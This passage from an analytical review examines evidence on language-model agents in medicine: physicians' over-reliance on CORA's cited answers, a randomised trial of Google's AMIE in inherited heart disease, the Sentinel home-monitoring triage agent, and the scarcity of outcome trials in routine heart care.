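In the second part of the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, drawn from those where CORA's search had succeeded. The physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. They first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, running on Llama 4, with its citations, and judged whether each cited passage supported that answer. Finally, they could change their own answer.

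The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across the 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers (51%) and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones (4.4%). At those rates, a physician who already answered about 92% of such questions correctly would make as many new errors as corrections.

In 48 decisions the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and physicians abandoned their right answer in 17 of them. The other six of the 23 reversals must have happened when CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, so they look more like slips or second thoughts than over-reliance. Some of the corrections could also have come from reconsidering the question, which can't be ruled out because no group of physicians took a second look without CORA.

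The physicians were also less accurate with CORA than CORA was alone. The published counts imply that CORA answered correctly in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians who always adopted its answer would have corrected all 171 of their wrong answers that CORA got right, instead of 110, but they would also have lost all 48 of their right answers that CORA got wrong, instead of 17. Their caution avoided 31 errors but missed 61 corrections. The same caution could have raised their score above CORA's on a set of questions where CORA was less accurate.

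### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations strongly predicted whether physicians changed their minds. The table covers decisions in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| Situation and outcome | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
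| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support its answer, physicians gave up a correct answer 15 times out of 23. When no citation seemed supportive, they did so 2 times out of 25. The comparison includes only 48 decisions, so these rates are imprecise, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

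The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. In the decisions covered by the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 with a supportive citation (84%) and in 50 of the 75 without one (67%). But the physicians found the few wrong answers with convincing citations much harder to reject. Chanda and colleagues think passages on the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without containing the fact that would establish it.

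The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the physicians to switch to CORA's answers. The physicians rated each citation after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer might have judged the passage more generously. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer might also have been more likely both to see support in the passage and to switch. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it, and with no passage. They also argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, but this assumes the answer key was right, and the answer keys of medical benchmarks are sometimes wrong.

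A citation's format could also affect how much doctors trust it. The study hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and software highlighted the relevant sentences. In practice, a doctor would see the name of a respected medical society beside the passage, which might make a wrong answer even more persuasive.

The same thing could easily happen with heart guidelines. Suppose a model gives the 66-year-old man with atrial fibrillation a stroke score of 1 instead of 2, and then quotes the European guideline's advice for a score of 1. The quote is genuine and fits the score the model gave, so a doctor who checks only the quote will miss the mistake.

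### The AMIE trial

The strongest evidence on cardiologists comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical system from Google that runs on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trial, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient. One of the two, chosen at random, could also read AMIE's written assessment and ask AMIE questions.

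AMIE received only written test reports, while both cardiologists could also look at the original ECGs, ultrasound recordings and scans. Neither AMIE nor the cardiologists had the genetic test results. Each cardiologist recorded a likely diagnosis, further tests, a management plan and whether to refer the patient to a specialist centre. One of three subspecialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

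| Subspecialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Better assessment overall | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Better management plan | 45.8% | 29.9% |
| Better choice of further diagnostic tests | 43.9% | 30.8% |
| Contains a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Leaves out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The results on errors and omissions are the most convincing. When cardiologists used AMIE, 14 of 107 assessments contained a significant error, compared with 26 without it. Important omissions fell from 40 assessments to 19. According to comments that Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted into categories, unaided cardiologists often forgot genetic tests or family screening. A long, standard checklist might have prevented some of the same omissions.

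The overall preference for assisted assessments is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment in 50 cases and the unassisted one in 35, and rated 22 as ties. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a P value of 0.02, but their test treats the two preference percentages as if they came from separate groups, when both come from the same paired comparisons. A sign test, which compares the 50 cases with the 35, gives a P value of about 0.13, so the preference could be due to chance. The test for errors and omissions did account for the pairing.

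The subspecialists had no significant preference between assessments made with AMIE and those made without it on the diagnosis or the decision to refer. They also described some assisted assessments as too detailed or as jumping to conclusions. One assessment mentioned mavacamten, a drug for patients whose thickened heart muscle obstructs blood flow, although the patient had no obstruction. The comments don't show whether the idea came from AMIE or the cardiologist.

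The setting may also have favoured AMIE. The subspecialists came from the clinic where Google and Stanford researchers had adapted the system, and AMIE was given four example assessments by a subspecialist to imitate. Different subspecialists did the rating, but they may have shared habits and preferences. The patients had also already undergone many of the tests that a general cardiologist would need to order.

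### Whether the trial isolated the effect of search

The version of AMIE in the trial used web search. The supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* says that AMIE drafted an assessment, searched the web with queries it wrote itself, criticised the draft using the results, and then revised it. The researchers had tried different versions on five patients' cases, with and without search, self-criticism and worked examples. One subspecialist preferred the version with all three.

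The trial can't show how much the search contributed, because it compared cardiologists who had the complete system with cardiologists who had no AI help. AMIE without search might have prevented as many errors. The subspecialist's choices don't settle the question either, because they came from one reader and five cases, and each choice was between whole combinations of features. Testing a third group of cardiologists, using AMIE without search, would measure the search's contribution.

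The trial also provides little evidence about the measurement tools described earlier, because AMIE had no program to analyse an ECG or outline a ventricle and relied on human readers' written reports. The cardiologists who checked the original recordings found a clinically significant omission in fewer than 8% of these reports, so AMIE usually started from good information, with fewer errors than a system would have if it had to produce its own measurements.

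Missing information still caused mistakes. In one patient, an MRI scan and an echocardiogram gave different ejection fractions, and AMIE, which had not received the test dates, concluded that one of them was wrong. Both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two tests. A tool that returned the date with each measurement could have prevented the error.

### The errors that cardiologists noticed

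The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination in seven of the 107 cases (6.5%). In one, AMIE described an abnormal structure in the left ventricle that wasn't in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues write that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, but this count can't show whether that's true because it includes only the ones the cardiologists noticed.

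The answers from individual cardiologists in the supplement suggest that users differed greatly. One reported significant hallucinations in three of ten cases and said AMIE had slowed the work in seven. Another reported none in 14 cases and said AMIE had saved more than half the usual time in 13 of them. Those were 13 of the 25 large time savings in the whole trial. The two saw different patients, so AMIE may have made fewer mistakes with the second cardiologist's patients, but a doctor who checks less will also finish sooner and notice fewer errors.

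Cardiologists estimated that AMIE saved them time in half of the cases. To test whether they saved time by checking its work less carefully, researchers could insert known errors into some of AMIE's assessments and count how many each cardiologist caught.

### Sentinel and home monitoring

Sentinel is the agent closest to everyday heart care. Patients with heart failure and other chronic diseases often measure their blood pressure, weight and blood oxygen at home, but fixed alarm limits on these readings produce far more alerts than nurses can handle. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sentinel looks up the patient's record and sorts each reading into one of four levels of urgency. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools, most of which retrieve parts of the record.

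For each new reading, Sentinel looks up the patient's age, diagnoses, medicines, recent visits and earlier readings, then chooses what else to look up. It averaged ten tool calls per reading, with 14 for emergencies and nine for readings that needed no action. Sentinel needs the patient's record to interpret a reading, because a low oxygen level might be normal for a patient with chronic lung disease but alarming for another.

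The researchers compared Sentinel's ratings with the majority opinion of three clinicians on each reading. About a third of the patients had heart failure. Sentinel recognised 23 of 24 emergencies and 92 of 104 readings that needed action within a day. It also flagged 52 of the 363 readings that the clinicians considered less urgent, so about a third of its alerts were false alarms by this standard. In a separate test, Sentinel rated each reading five times and gave the same rating every time for 83% of them.

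The paper also reports that Sentinel detected 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60.0% for individual clinicians. Part of that gap may be because the clinicians worked from prepared summaries while Sentinel could search the record. The clinicians' low figure also means that they often disagreed about what counted as an emergency, so their majority opinion is an uncertain standard. Two reviewers later re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had overrated most by that standard, and eventually agreed with Sentinel on all of them.

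The test of Sentinel used past readings and affected no treatment, although the study describes the system as deployed in patient care. All the researchers work for AnsibleHealth, which developed Sentinel. They didn't run the same model without its tools, so the comparison shows how well the complete system works but not how many errors the record searches corrected.

Better sorting of alerts doesn't necessarily improve patients' health either. In the earlier TIM-HF2 trial, home monitoring reduced deaths among heart failure patients by 30%. Doctors staffed the monitoring centre around the clock and could change patients' medicines. Sentinel might make such a service cheaper, but a trial would have to show that patients do as well when an agent selects which readings the doctors see.

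### How much evidence exists from routine heart care

There is very little evidence on whether these agents improve patients' health. No published trial seems to have assigned patients in routine heart care to treatment with or without a tool-using language model and then measured their health. The studies of HeartAgent, AMIE and Sentinel all used past cases. Doctors already use search-based services such as OpenEvidence for real clinical questions, but OpenEvidence's score on board questions doesn't show whether its answers improve treatment. Buzby reported that AI drafts of ultrasound reports were noninferior to human ones in the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, but the trial didn't test a language model that chooses its own tools.

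Larger claims usually refer to a broader category of AI than agents. *From assistance to autonomy*, an August 2026 review of AI agents in heart medicine, reports that 85% of AI interventions improved cardiovascular outcomes in 13 studies with 22,641 participants. That figure covers AI interventions in general, which can include conventional ECG classifiers, so it is not evidence for tool-using agents. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, from October 2026, notes that relatively few studies have tested language models through the complete diagnosis and treatment of real patients.

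*CardioBench* concludes that its results don't support letting any of the tested models work autonomously. It calls for studies of doctors working with models that measure patient outcomes, time saved, how many errors doctors catch, and how often doctors trust the model too much. The CORA study measured the last two in dermatology, but with written questions instead of patients.

A US government programme may produce the first large trials. In September 2026, the health research agency ARPA-H chose several teams to develop agents that support heart failure patients between visits and alert staff when necessary. Hughes (2026) reports an investment of $62 million in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*. Duke University will lead a separate group that tests the agents in five large health systems and in rural clinics. In Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI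 to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, Manesh Patel, Duke's head of cardiology, describes medical AI today as "great promise but little proof".

One of the chosen companies, Atman Health, plans to keep treatment decisions out of the language model. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes a system in which the language model talks to patients and interprets their records, while a separate program with more than 9,000 fixed criteria decides on medicines. The program records the reasons for each recommendation so that a cardiologist can check them. It will run in the background at one hospital before the company seeks approval from US regulators, which it aims to do within two years.

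Fixed rules should prevent the model from inventing a dose or giving different advice on the same facts. But like the risk calculators, they depend on the model to supply the right inputs. The background test could check each input against the record, as well as comparing the final recommendations with those of cardiologists.
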